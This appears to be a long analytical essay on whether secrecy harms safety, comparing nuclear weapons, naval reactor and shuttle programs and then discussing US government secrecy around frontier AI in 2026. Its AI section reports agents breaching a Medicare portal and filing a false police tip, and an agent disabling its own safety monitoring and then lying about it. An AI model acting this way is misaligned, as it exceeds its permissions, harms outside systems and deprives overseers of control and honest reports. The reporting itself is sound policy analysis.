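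Christensen also found that the AEC had put pressure on veterinarians who initially blamed radiation. An AEC adviser sent one of them, Robert Thompsett, a model letter withdrawing his opinion, which Thompsett signed with minor changes. When the ranchers asked in writing whether any investigator disagreed with the official findings, the government answered that it knew of nobody who "now disagrees", concealing how some investigators had come to change their minds.

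In *Bulloch v. United States* (1985), the Tenth Circuit reversed the decision. The majority held that the ranchers had been able to see all the data before the first trial, including the veterinarians' changing opinions, and had chosen what to use. It said the Hanford results had been public since 1953, whereas Christensen had found that the complete report did not appear until 1957. It also said that every surviving witness accused of suppressing evidence had denied it. Even if evidence had been withheld from the ranchers, the majority held, that was not fraud on the court, which required corrupting the court itself. Two judges dissented, objecting that the circuit had never before overturned a trial judge's decision to grant a new trial on such grounds.

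The appeals court had good reasons to doubt that the government had kept the ranchers entirely uninformed. Robert Veenstra, a veterinarian, had testified in their favor in 1956, saying that radiation had contributed to the losses. But the AEC's staff knew why the lamb report mattered, while the ranchers would have had to recognize its importance from a citation. The government could benefit from that difference without classifying the report.

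Neither ruling settled what killed the sheep. Government experts emphasized that the Utah ewes had normal thyroids, unlike the ewes in the Hanford experiment. However, investigators could examine only survivors because the ranchers had already destroyed the carcasses. In 1990 Congress passed a compensation law for people harmed by fallout, but a House committee removed a provision for the sheep ranchers, according to the Deseret News' *Justice still eludes sheep ranchers* (1990). The Dugway ranchers, by contrast, had received payment soon after their sheep died in 1968.

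### Immunity for official decisions

The Tort Claims Act has an exception for "discretionary functions", meaning choices the law leaves to an official's judgment. Congress wanted to keep judges from second-guessing government policy. The U.S. Supreme Court read the exception broadly in *Dalehite v. United States* (1953), when it dismissed claims that the government had been careless in making, labeling and shipping a dangerous fertilizer.

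The family of Edward Nevin ran into this exception when they sued over his death, which they blamed on the Army's 1950 germ test in San Francisco. Secrecy had kept them from learning of the test for 26 years. In the Ninth Circuit's *Nevin v. United States* (1983), they conceded that choosing the city was a policy decision but argued that choosing the bacterium was not. The majority ruled that both were policy decisions, because General Anthony McAuliffe, who headed the Army's chemical branch, had personally approved the strain after weighing the medical risks against national security and "a need for secrecy". They ordered the case dismissed.

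Judge William Norris disagreed with the majority on immunity. He argued that choosing a harmless bacterium was a medical decision, much like those courts review in malpractice suits. He would still have ruled against the family, because the trial judge had found that the Army's bacteria did not cause Nevin's death.

The Supreme Court later limited the exception in *Berkovitz by Berkovitz*, a 1988 case about a polio vaccine, by holding that officials have no discretion to break a mandatory safety rule. The ruling helps plaintiffs only if they can find out what the rule was and whether officials followed it. Congress also made the government the defendant in place of its contractors in suits over atomic tests, and a federal judge then dismissed a group of these suits, partly under the same exception.

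### The rule against classifying mistakes

President Truman limited classification to national security in 1951, but the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments found that officials continued to keep secrets for public relations reasons into the early 1970s. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009, now forbids officials to classify information, or keep it classified, in order to "conceal violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to prevent embarrassment. The rule is about motive, so an official may still classify an embarrassing report if releasing it could damage national security.

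Agencies mostly enforce the order on themselves. Employees with clearances can challenge a classification and appeal to an interagency panel. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, monitors the system and reports violations to the agency concerned, which can reprimand, suspend or dismiss those responsible. The order does not override the Atomic Energy Act, which governs Restricted Data, but DOE's own regulations contain a similar ban.

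It is unclear how often anyone uses the rule against classifying information to hide mistakes. There seems to be no public count of cases in which officials were found to have broken it. Violations are hard to prove because a challenger needs evidence of the official's motive, and the official can usually point to some security reason as well. People outside the government can request declassification, but they first have to know roughly what to ask for.

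### Hazel O'Leary's openness campaign

Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary released far more information than individual challenges were likely to release. On 7 December 1993 she announced the largest declassification in the Department of Energy's history, followed by others in 1994 and 1996. She disclosed a complete list of American nuclear tests, the size of the plutonium and enriched uranium stockpiles, and most of the classified research on fusion using lasers and similar methods. The Department of Energy (1997) reported that its staff reviewed about 6.2 million pages in fiscal year 1996 and found that 3.5 million could be declassified.

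Some of the releases were directly useful for safety. People living near weapons plants could learn how much plutonium each site held, and DOE published information that allowed a better assessment of the mercury pollution at Oak Ridge. After an Albuquerque newspaper reported on the plutonium injections, O'Leary also promised to open the records of radiation experiments. Few of those records were still classified, but they were hard to find among 3.2 million cubic feet of files, so declassification alone would not have given former subjects the evidence they needed.

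The campaign met strong resistance. A Washington Times columnist called the first announcement the most devastating attack on American national security since Pearl Harbor, whose anniversary fell on the same day. In 1998 Congress, worried that agencies were accidentally releasing nuclear weapons information, required closer checks of old records before declassification. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists, who observed the campaign closely, considers it the biggest break in nuclear secrecy since 1945. But he concedes its lasting effect was limited, because O'Leary's successors behaved more like the secretaries before her.

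## Is secrecy the cause? Comparing secret and open programs

Secret programs have often also been rushed, badly regulated or run by governments that punished bad news, so it is easy to blame secrecy for harm that had another cause. In *Chernobyl*, Shlyakhter and Wilson (1992) called the accident the inevitable result of secrecy, although they also blamed bad design and management. If they were right about secrecy, secret programs should generally have worse safety records than open ones, but several programs do not fit that pattern.

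### The US Navy's reactors

The US Navy has run nuclear-powered ships since the submarine *Nautilus* put to sea in 1955. Much of the information about their reactors is classified, and the law also restricts much of what is unclassified. The Navy and DOE jointly run the program, called Naval Reactors.

Most of what outsiders know about its record comes from the program itself. In a statement in the files of the NRC, made 26 years after the first prototype started up, the program reported more than 1,800 reactor-years of operation on ships without a reactor accident. (A reactor-year is one reactor running for one year.)

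Congressional auditors have checked part of this record. GAO (1980) investigated 17 allegations by two former instructors at a training reactor in Connecticut. A larger audit, GAO (1991), followed complaints about the Knolls laboratory in New York State. The auditors wrote to more than 4,000 workers there, inviting them to make contact outside working hours, and read thousands of classified documents. They found no unsafe conditions and no sign that anyone had exceeded the federal radiation limit since 1967. The Naval Reactors Historical Association quotes a GAO witness who had often testified about DOE's problems and was pleased to discuss "a positive program in DOE".

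The audit covered laboratories and land-based training reactors, but no ships. The training reactors had run for 247 reactor-years without damaging their fuel, which was GAO's test of a significant accident. As with the weapon accidents, a clean record limits the estimated risk only loosely. Even if accidents happened on average once every 80 or so reactor-years, there would be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in 247. The 1,800 reactor-years at sea would tighten the limit to about one accident in 600 reactor-years, but GAO did not check the ships' record. The training reactors were also small and seldom ran at full power. Together, the seven then in operation produced less power than one typical commercial reactor.

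### Why the program may have done well

Unlike Chernobyl, the Navy's reactor program has a single office that approves the designs, writes the safety rules, trains the operators and is accountable for the results. Admiral Hyman Rickover ran the office for more than 30 years, and later directors have served terms of about eight years.

Staff must report even trivial departures from procedure. By July 1990, staff at the training reactors had filed more than 12,000 incident reports, about one a week for each reactor. In one incident, a student pulled the wrong fuses and the reactor shut itself down. In another, a worker entered the reactor compartment without his pocket radiation meter, although he was wearing his main one. Each report stayed open until the contractor had fixed the problem. The program's field offices carried out 919 formal audits in three years.

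The law exempts Naval Reactors from outside nuclear regulation, but the program asked civilian regulators to review its designs. After the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) objected that one training reactor could release too much radiation in an accident, Naval Reactors ordered changes. It also learned from the civilian industry's published experience. Between January 1988 and August 1990, one of its laboratories reviewed 360 NRC notices about faulty or unreliable parts and found 30 that applied to its own reactors. The civilian industry could learn much less from the secret naval program.

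The program did worse on ordinary industrial hazards. In 1986 Navy personnel removing asbestos at a New York site breathed more of it than federal standards allowed, and investigators blamed basic weaknesses in how Knolls planned and controlled the work. Both laboratories had also buried chemical waste in ways that later polluted groundwater.

GAO found little sign that officials used classification to hide problems. It questioned 11 classified documents, and the program's own reviewers agreed that six contained nothing secret. One was about an employee who got a mild shock from a vending machine. But the auditors thought secrecy had made the public more suspicious of the laboratories.

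### The loss of the *Thresher*

On 10 April 1963 the nuclear submarine USS *Thresher* sank during a deep dive east of Cape Cod, killing all 129 people aboard. Navy investigators concluded that a seawater pipe had probably burst and that the flooding had led the reactor to shut down. The crew then had no power to drive the submarine upward and could not empty the ballast tanks fast enough to float it. Some specialists dispute this sequence. The Navy does not count the loss as a reactor accident, although the shutdown may have deprived the crew of their best chance of surfacing.

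During the submarine's last overhaul, shipyard workers had tested a sample of its pipe joints and found many below standard. In December 1963 the Navy created SUBSAFE, a program for certifying the parts that keep water out of a submarine or help it surface after flooding. Builders must prove with documents that each part meets the standard. The managers responsible for cost and schedule cannot waive a requirement unless separate technical and safety authorities agree.

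The Navy lost 16 submarines to causes other than combat between 1915 and 1963. It has lost one since, the *Scorpion* in 1968, which had not received full SUBSAFE certification. Better technology probably explains some of the improvement. Most of the *Thresher* inquiry stayed secret until a retired submarine officer sued for it. The Navy began releasing the papers in 2020, 57 years after it had started the repairs.

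### Soviet submarines and warheads

The Soviet navy kept its reactors at least as secret as the Americans did, but its safety record was much worse. In July 1961 a cooling system failed on the submarine K-19, and eight men who had worked near the reactor died of radiation within weeks. Nine men died after a reactor accident on another submarine, K-27, in 1968. In August 1985 a reactor exploded during refueling at Chazhma Bay, near Vladivostok, killing ten. The Soviet public learned of these accidents only around the time the country collapsed. Accidents remained common in the Russian fleet. Kofman's *5 things you need to know about last week's explosion in Russia* counts at least six submarine fires between 2006 and August 2019.

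The Soviet and American navies were both secretive, so secrecy cannot explain the difference in their safety records. Soviet shipyards were rushing to catch up with the Americans, and the submarine K-19 went to sea without a proper backup cooling system.

With nuclear weapons, the more secretive country may have had the better safety record. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, found only a few known Soviet accidents that damaged or endangered a warhead, apart from those at sea. The main reason was that the Soviet Union chose not to keep armed bombers in the air or on runway alert, as the United States did before the crashes at Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule. A separate branch of the military stored most of the weapons. Two missiles exploded in their silos in 1967, and Podvig thinks stricter procedures probably prevented more such accidents. One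 precaution was to attach the warhead only after the missile was in its silo and fueled.

The navy lost three submarines carrying a total of 25 nuclear weapons. In 1976 or 1977, a crew loading a missile at Vilyuchinsk, on the Pacific coast, damaged its fuel tanks. The missile exploded and threw its warhead into the bay, where searchers recovered it undamaged.

It is hard to know how complete this record is. Podvig relied mostly on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because almost no documents are available. He is fairly confident that the most serious accidents are known. But in a 2026 post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project, he mentioned two accidents he had left out because he had heard about them only in conversation. In one of these accounts, a crew accidentally launched a torpedo or cruise missile across a harbor while loading it.

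Podvig also could not tell whether Soviet institutions had learned from their mistakes. In January 1978 an officer showing a party official around a radar station simulated a Chinese missile attack without telling his superiors, and the alarm reached the General Staff. In March 1979 the warning system again registered test data as a real missile. The repetition suggests that any lesson from the first false alarm had not spread far enough, and Podvig considers secrecy and compartmentalization likely obstacles to such learning.

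### Warnings that open programs ignored

On 28 March 1979 a relief valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, a commercial power plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency cooling water, and about half the core melted. Eighteen months earlier the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. Operators there had also cut back the water, but they realized what was wrong in time. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors then urged it to send clearer instructions. The company had not done so by the time of the Pennsylvania accident, although no secrecy law prevented it.

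NASA launched the space shuttle *Challenger* in front of television cameras on 28 January 1986, and it broke apart 73 seconds later, killing all seven astronauts. Hot gas had escaped through a rubber seal in a booster rocket. Engineers had seen damage to such seals since 1981. On the night before the launch they advised waiting for warmer weather, but managers at NASA and the booster's manufacturer decided to go ahead.

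Public inquiries brought large changes after both accidents. Regulators required power companies to improve control rooms and training, and the companies set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and share lessons. NASA redesigned the rocket joint and did not fly again until September 1988. But in 2003 it lost the shuttle *Columbia* to a piece of insulating foam, after seeing foam hit earlier shuttles without disaster. *Organizational Disasters* (Choo, 2008) uses *Columbia* and several corporate failures to show how blind spots, denial of risk and organizational barriers can keep people from acting on warnings. Naval Reactors and SUBSAFE were two of the programs that the *Columbia* investigators chose as better models.

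### How long disclosure and repair took

The table below lists the main cases by date, with the *Thresher*, Three Mile Island and *Challenger* for comparison. "Insiders knew" means someone in the program had recognized the fault or the harm, even if the people in charge had not accepted it.

| Case | Event | Insiders knew | Public disclosure | Repair | What forced disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
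| Hanford iodine | 1944–57 | 1944 | 1986 | 1948–49 | Local activists and newspapers |
| Waycross bomber crash | 1948 | By 1950 | 1996 | Unknown | Declassification of old reports |
| San Francisco germ test | 1950 | Harm disputed | 1976 | Tests ended 1969 | A newspaper |
| Y-12 mercury | 1950s–60s | By 1977 | 1983 | Unclear | A newspaper's request |
| Mayak waste tank | 1957 | 1957 | 1976; admitted 1989 | Unknown | An exiled scientist |
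| Rocky Flats waste drums | 1959–69 | 1959–64 | 1970 | 1969 | Independent soil tests |
| Goldsboro bombs | 1961 | 1961 | 2013 | From 1977, in new weapons | A records request |
| *Thresher* | 1963 | 1962–63 | 1963; most papers from 2020 | From 1963 | The sinking, then a lawsuit |
| Bomb lost near Okinawa | 1965 | 1965 | 1981; true position 1989 | None | Researchers using Navy records |
| Dugway sheep | 1968 | 1968 | 1968 | 1968–69 | A senator |
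| Rocky Flats fire | 1969 | 1957 | 1969–70 | From 1969 | Visible smoke, then soil tests |
| Hanford ferrocyanide tanks | No explosion | 1970s | 1989 | Closed 1996 | Release of a 1984 study |
| SRAM-A missile | No explosion | 1974 | 1990 | Off alert 1990 | Testimony and a news report |
| Three Mile Island | 1979 | 1977 | 1979 | From 1979 | The accident |
| Sverdlovsk anthrax | 1979 | 1979 | 1980; admitted 1992 | Unknown | An émigré magazine |
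| Chernobyl control rods | 1986 | 1983 | 1987 | 1986–91 | Foreign analysts |
| *Challenger* | 1986 | 1981 | 1986 | 1988 | The accident |
| Dugway live anthrax | Until 2015 | 2015 | 2015 | Unclear | A private laboratory |

In the secret programs, the public usually learned of the fault years or decades after insiders did, and an outsider was usually responsible for the disclosure. The delay was shorter for Three Mile Island and *Challenger*, but only because the accidents drew attention to the old warnings. Few people outside either program had noticed those warnings before the accidents.

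The pattern for repairs is less clear. Hanford cut its iodine releases 37 years before the public learned of them, and Rocky Flats covered its contaminated field shortly before disclosure. The SRAM-A missile came off alert only after its dangers became public. The dates are therefore better evidence that secrecy delays public knowledge than that it delays repairs.

Dates alone are not enough to establish why a repair took so long, or how long it would have taken in an open program. The "insiders knew" column also depends on hindsight. *Assessing and Managing Emerging Risks* (Barrager and North, 2010) quotes the National Academy of Engineering's observation that investigators commonly find missed signals and dismissed alerts after a catastrophe. A warning that looks obvious afterwards may have been one of hundreds a manager received, most of them about things that never went wrong. This objection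 applies less to the 1974 letter about aircraft weapons, because specialists repeated the warning for years without waiting for an accident to confirm it.

### Haste, production and authoritarian rule

Some comparisons can partly separate secrecy from other causes. Naval Reactors and the weapons plants belonged to the same department, worked under the same secrecy law and largely regulated themselves. Naval Reactors' better safety record suggests that secrecy and self-regulation together are not enough to make a program unsafe. But the Navy had an unusual incentive to be careful, because its nuclear ships visited more than 50 foreign countries and US dependencies that accepted them on assurances of safety. A serious accident could have closed those ports to the Navy. Weapons plants such as Rocky Flats, which made plutonium parts, did not need foreign permission to operate.

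Wartime haste accounts for less than half of Hanford's iodine releases, and pressure to produce probably mattered more at Rocky Flats. Open programs face similar pressure. NASA, for example, had promised frequent shuttle flights and was trying to keep to a crowded schedule.

Authoritarian rule made Soviet secrecy harder to challenge, but it does not explain the longest delays in disclosure. The Soviet government took 32 years to admit the Mayak explosion, while Hanford's neighbors waited 42 years from the plant's opening for its monitoring records. The two countries differed more after disclosure, when Americans could sue the companies that ran Hanford, question officials in Congress and demand more documents. Secrecy is probably most dangerous when the people in charge have reasons not to act and nobody else has the information needed to force them to.

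### The accidents nobody has heard of

Any list of secret accidents includes only those that have since become public. An accident in 2000 that stayed hidden for as long as the details of Goldsboro did would not become public until 2052. Recent secret programs may therefore look safer than they are, and the average delay in the table is probably too short.

Selective reporting can also make secret programs look worse. Journalists and historians write about poisoned towns and lost bombs, and seldom about routine repairs. Outsiders know about the quick recall of the faulty Walleye circuit boards mainly because a retired Sandia engineer wrote a history. Closed files may contain many similar successes or very few.

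The largest study of hidden risks has the same difficulty. *Causes of Failures in Intra- and Inter-organizational Risk Information Transmission* (Chernov, 2015), a thesis that includes a book written with Didier Sornette, examines more than 25 disasters in detail, from Chernobyl and Bhopal to the collapse of Enron. The book identifies about 30 reasons why people concealed risks. A culture of "no bad news" appears in most of the cases, along with short-term targets and employees' wish to look good to their superiors. National security secrecy appears in only four entries: Chernobyl, *Challenger*, the Soviet army's lack of preparation for the German invasion in 1941, and a combined entry on the Spanish flu and SARS.

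This is good evidence that people hide risks even without a classification system. But most of the cases come from civilian industry and finance, where officials seldom classify anything, so the low count is weak evidence about weapons programs. *Challenger* is also a less clear example of an open program if, as Chernov believes, national security secrecy affected it.

Chernov and Sornette chose disasters in which they believed concealment had played a part, so their sample cannot be used to calculate how much concealment raises the risk. Suppose 90 percent of all large organizations hide some risks. A researcher who picked 25 disasters at random would expect to find concealment in 22 or 23 of them, even if it had never caused any harm. Chernov and Sornette acknowledge the problem, noting that many organizations conceal risks for years without a catastrophe. A useful comparison would also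 need organizations that hid similar risks and had no accident, and organizations that reported them and had one anyway. A follow-up paper, *Factors That Obstruct the Reporting of Information About Risks* (Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues, 2023), examines obstacles to reporting risks in companies that run critical infrastructure.

### Confidential reports in aviation

Some secrecy makes people more willing to report mistakes. In December 1974 the crew of an airliner approaching Washington misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia. All 92 people aboard died. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. That airline warned its own pilots, but the industry had no good way to warn pilots at other airlines.

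In 1976 the US aviation regulator and NASA set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots and controllers can report their mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish anyone. NASA removes identifying details before adding reports to a public database. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

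This kind of confidentiality protects the person who reports a mistake while letting others learn from it. Under classification, by contrast, the employer may know who reported a fault while engineers elsewhere never hear about it. The nuclear power companies' institute shares technical lessons among its members but keeps its ratings of individual plants private. This privacy may encourage frankness, but neighbors of a badly rated plant cannot use the rating to demand repairs.

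Even a trusted reporting system produces incomplete data. Pilots choose whether to report to NASA, so a rise in reports about a runway could mean that the runway has become more dangerous or that more pilots have started reporting.

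## Secrecy around frontier AI in 2026

The most capable AI models, known as frontier models, come mainly from private companies. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. For years, most of the secrecy around their models was commercial. In 2026 the US government began testing them with a classified benchmark and reviewing some before release, under rules it has not published. It also asked the companies to stop work on one sensitive branch of mathematics.

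A company can protect a model's design as a trade secret and bind its employees by contract, but unlike someone who holds classified information, it can publish the design whenever it likes. No American law makes AI research "born classified", as nuclear weapons information is, so a discovery in a company's laboratory normally starts out as the company's own secret.

### What Executive Order 14409 says

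On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified benchmark, or standard set of tests, for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, decides when a model counts as a "covered frontier model", after consulting other officials, including the national cyber director.

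The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark. One plausible reason is that the test tasks could contain working methods of attack. Another is that a developer who knew the tasks could train a model to score well or badly on them. But classification also prevents outsiders from checking whether the threshold is sensible. Officials may share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", which permits review by outside experts but does not require it.

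The same agencies also had to design a voluntary framework in which a developer can ask whether its model is covered and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. The order states that nothing in the section creating the framework authorizes a mandatory license or permit for releasing a model.

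The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the voluntary system will have gaps if major developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal computer systems could attract attackers. The report adds that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. The government can therefore stop a model without relying on the voluntary framework.

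### The unpublished framework

The White House finished the framework by its 1 August deadline but would not disclose its contents. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. At that point the benchmark and the thresholds were classified, and the framework was unclassified but not public. Later that month the NSA's deputy director would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta (2026) in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*.

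Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group, requested the White House's AI framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued within a month. Its complaint described a "secret de facto regulatory regime", according to Law360's *Watchdog Sues To Unmask Feds' 'Secret' Frontier AI Review*. More than two dozen organizations from the left and the right also asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). In September, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the terms on which companies join a related clearinghouse for software flaws, the identity of the trusted partners, and the legal authority for the program.

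The government answered in a letter on 30 October that it would release nothing. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a small outlet's summary of the letter and its index, counts 30 records totaling 60 pages. They include a seven-page document dated 31 July, "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September. The letter covered four agencies, not including the NSA.

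The government cited three exemptions for the seven-page document, covering classified information, material that another law keeps secret, and internal deliberations and legal advice. The exemption for classified information seems to conflict with the August description of the framework as unclassified. Officials may have classified it later, or the earlier description may have been wrong or incomplete.

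There is less reason to hide the framework than to hide the benchmark. Knowing who reviews a model, how long the review lasts and what right of appeal exists would not help anyone attack a computer. Some details could be sensitive, such as the abilities that worry the NSA most, but the government maintained that it could not separate out any part of the text for release. In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who could read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

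### The testing center that stopped publishing

The Commerce Department has a small center that tests AI models for safety and security. It was recently renamed from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred term for AI. The center used to publish reports on how safely certain models performed, but it stopped, and in August Congress began asking why.

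The Associated Press, citing two anonymous former officials, reported in November that officials had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, 2026). Critics feared the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The center has no permanent director and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

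The White House did not answer the agency's specific questions about the center. It replied with a general statement about its new task force and a report on AI risks that the president had commissioned. The center's silence began before the new reporting arrangement became known, so the arrangement may not have caused it. Staff departures and the lack of a director could also have slowed publication. No official has publicly attributed the silence to classification. Reports can go unpublished without being classified, as the Army's 1970 report on the Dugway sheep did for 20 years after officials declassified it.

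The government's earlier testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI also did not provide for public transparency, according to the Congressional Research Service. The center had published reports by choice and could stop without breaking a rule.

### A strong case for secrecy

The best argument for secrecy in AI so far comes from encryption. Encryption relies on mathematical problems that are easy to set and very hard to solve. For example, a computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product may take far longer than anyone can wait. If somebody finds a shortcut, it weakens every system that relies on the same problem. Engineers cannot repair the mathematics, so users must switch to encryption based on a different problem.

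On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) describes the weaknesses as mathematical and not an immediate threat to the public. The companies named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They had told the government first and consulted it about "what to disclose and when".

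A replacement called "post-quantum" encryption was already available. It uses different mathematics, chosen to resist future quantum computers, and the companies reported that the new weaknesses do not affect the federal standards for it. NIST (2026), which sets those standards, remained confident in them and urged organizations to switch faster. Anthropic and OpenAI moved up their own switch by several years, to the first half of 2027.

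Users can therefore protect themselves without knowing how the attack works, while an attacker would gain much from knowing the method. Publishing it would also endanger old messages, because a spy agency that has already copied encrypted traffic could read it later, even if the sender has since changed systems. The Navy had a similar reason to hide the flaw in its Polaris missile until it had made repairs. But the Navy could repair its own missiles, whereas thousands of organizations have to replace their encryption, so the government had to issue some kind of public warning.

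On 2 December, in a joint statement with two other agencies, the NSA disclosed that American companies had made discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*, reported that the NSA also urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks, in a separate notice, to "immediately accelerate" their switch. That notice called the discoveries "a significant threat", according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026). Both assessments can be true, since a danger can be serious without being immediate, but readers had no details to reconcile them.

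The warnings confused many people. Geller (2026), in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion*, reported that experts saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption. At least one organization outside the US government and the companies has checked the discovery. Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the Americans had briefed, confirmed that it was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). Cryptographers without such access still have to trust the official assessment.

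### The NSA's private requests

VandeHei (2026) traces the affair to private talks that began in the summer (*The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, Axios, 6 December). The companies told the NSA and the Commerce Department's testing center that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked them to pause, partly because intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work.

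Reuters reported that all three companies had done so. Its story, carried by Geo News as *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), cited unnamed sources who dated Anthropic's pause to October and the halt at Google to November. The NSA was also considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work at AI companies and give the agency a first look at significant findings. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

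Such rules would make company secrets more like government secrets. One source told Reuters that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if the government classified it. Another objection is that the pause may hold back only Americans. Christopher Soghoian, an independent security expert, told Reuters that nobody can "maintain a monopoly over math". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, instead defended the government's right to decide who sees such work.

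The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence by breaking other people's encryption, so it could benefit if foreign governments kept using a weak system. Its public call for a faster switch is evidence that it did not act on that interest in this case, although it aimed its most urgent advice at American government networks.

VandeHei also reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several models and that the NSA sometimes slows unreleased ones, which he compares to "a secret regulatory regime". He approves of the government's caution but finds it unclear why officials hide the heavier regulation. His report does not name the models, and outsiders cannot tell whether the companies agreed freely or felt they had no choice. The argument for withholding a code-breaking method does not justify also hiding the number of rejected models or the general reasons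 for rejecting them.

### Two incidents that came out late

Companies can also be slow to disclose problems that are not classified. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, breached a data portal run by Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

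In July an Anthropic model, Claude Haiku 4.5, submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, and the police system marked it as spam. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites* (2026) and a Fortune article describe the case. The police objected to a two-month delay in detecting and reporting it. Part of that delay may have passed before anyone at Anthropic noticed the tip. In October Anthropic published an account of this and other unintended actions, and it suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations.

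These delays were short compared with the decades that Hanford's neighbors waited. But both incidents involved other people's computers, and the owners could in principle have found traces. If a similar model misbehaved on a closed government network, there might be no outside victim to notice.

### Which reporting laws apply

Several laws now require AI developers to report serious incidents, but they cover a narrow range of events. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

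Such incidents include a loss of control that kills or injures someone. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. The Medicare breach and the false police tip injured nobody, so this law probably did not require them to be reported. OpenAI disclosed a closer case in October. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), an agent weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it. Whether the law covers this case depends on how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe.

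California's law exempts these reports from the state's public records act, so the public may not see them. The 15-day limit starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so the law does little about slow detection. A similar New York law, due to take effect in January 2027, sets a 72-hour limit. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

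None of these laws covers much classified work. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. The European act excludes AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. States generally cannot regulate federal agencies without permission from Congress, so they could not fine weapons plants over hazardous waste until Congress allowed it in 1992. Congress's intelligence committees can question agencies about classified AI work, but they usually do so in private.

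### Whether governments train frontier models in secret

It is not publicly known whether any government is training a frontier model in secret. Publicly, US policy is to use models that companies have built. According to the Congressional Research Service, a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs national security agencies to work with industry and make the most advanced models "broadly available" to their staff. Adapting or running a company's model on a classified network is a much smaller project than training a new one.

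The NSA's interest in seeing "all" models, and its alarm at the companies' progress in mathematics, suggest that it does not have a clearly better model of its own. This is weak evidence, because an agency with a secret model would still want to examine everyone else's. A large training run needs many chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide completely. But a government could do the training in a data center that also has an ordinary purpose, and someone who saw the building from outside would not know what was running in it.

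## What the weapons record implies for classified AI development

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at essentially all mental work. Researchers who take such a project seriously disagree about whether secrecy would make it safer or more dangerous, and both sides cite the history of the atomic bomb.

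### The case against a secret project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster and former OpenAI employee, argued against secrecy in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He expects whoever builds the first AGI to hide it for months, leaving only a few dozen people to work out whether it can be trusted. They would prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe to use. A similarly small group of executives and officials would read it and decide which objections to take seriously. The White House would hesitate to consult outside experts because any of them might leak.

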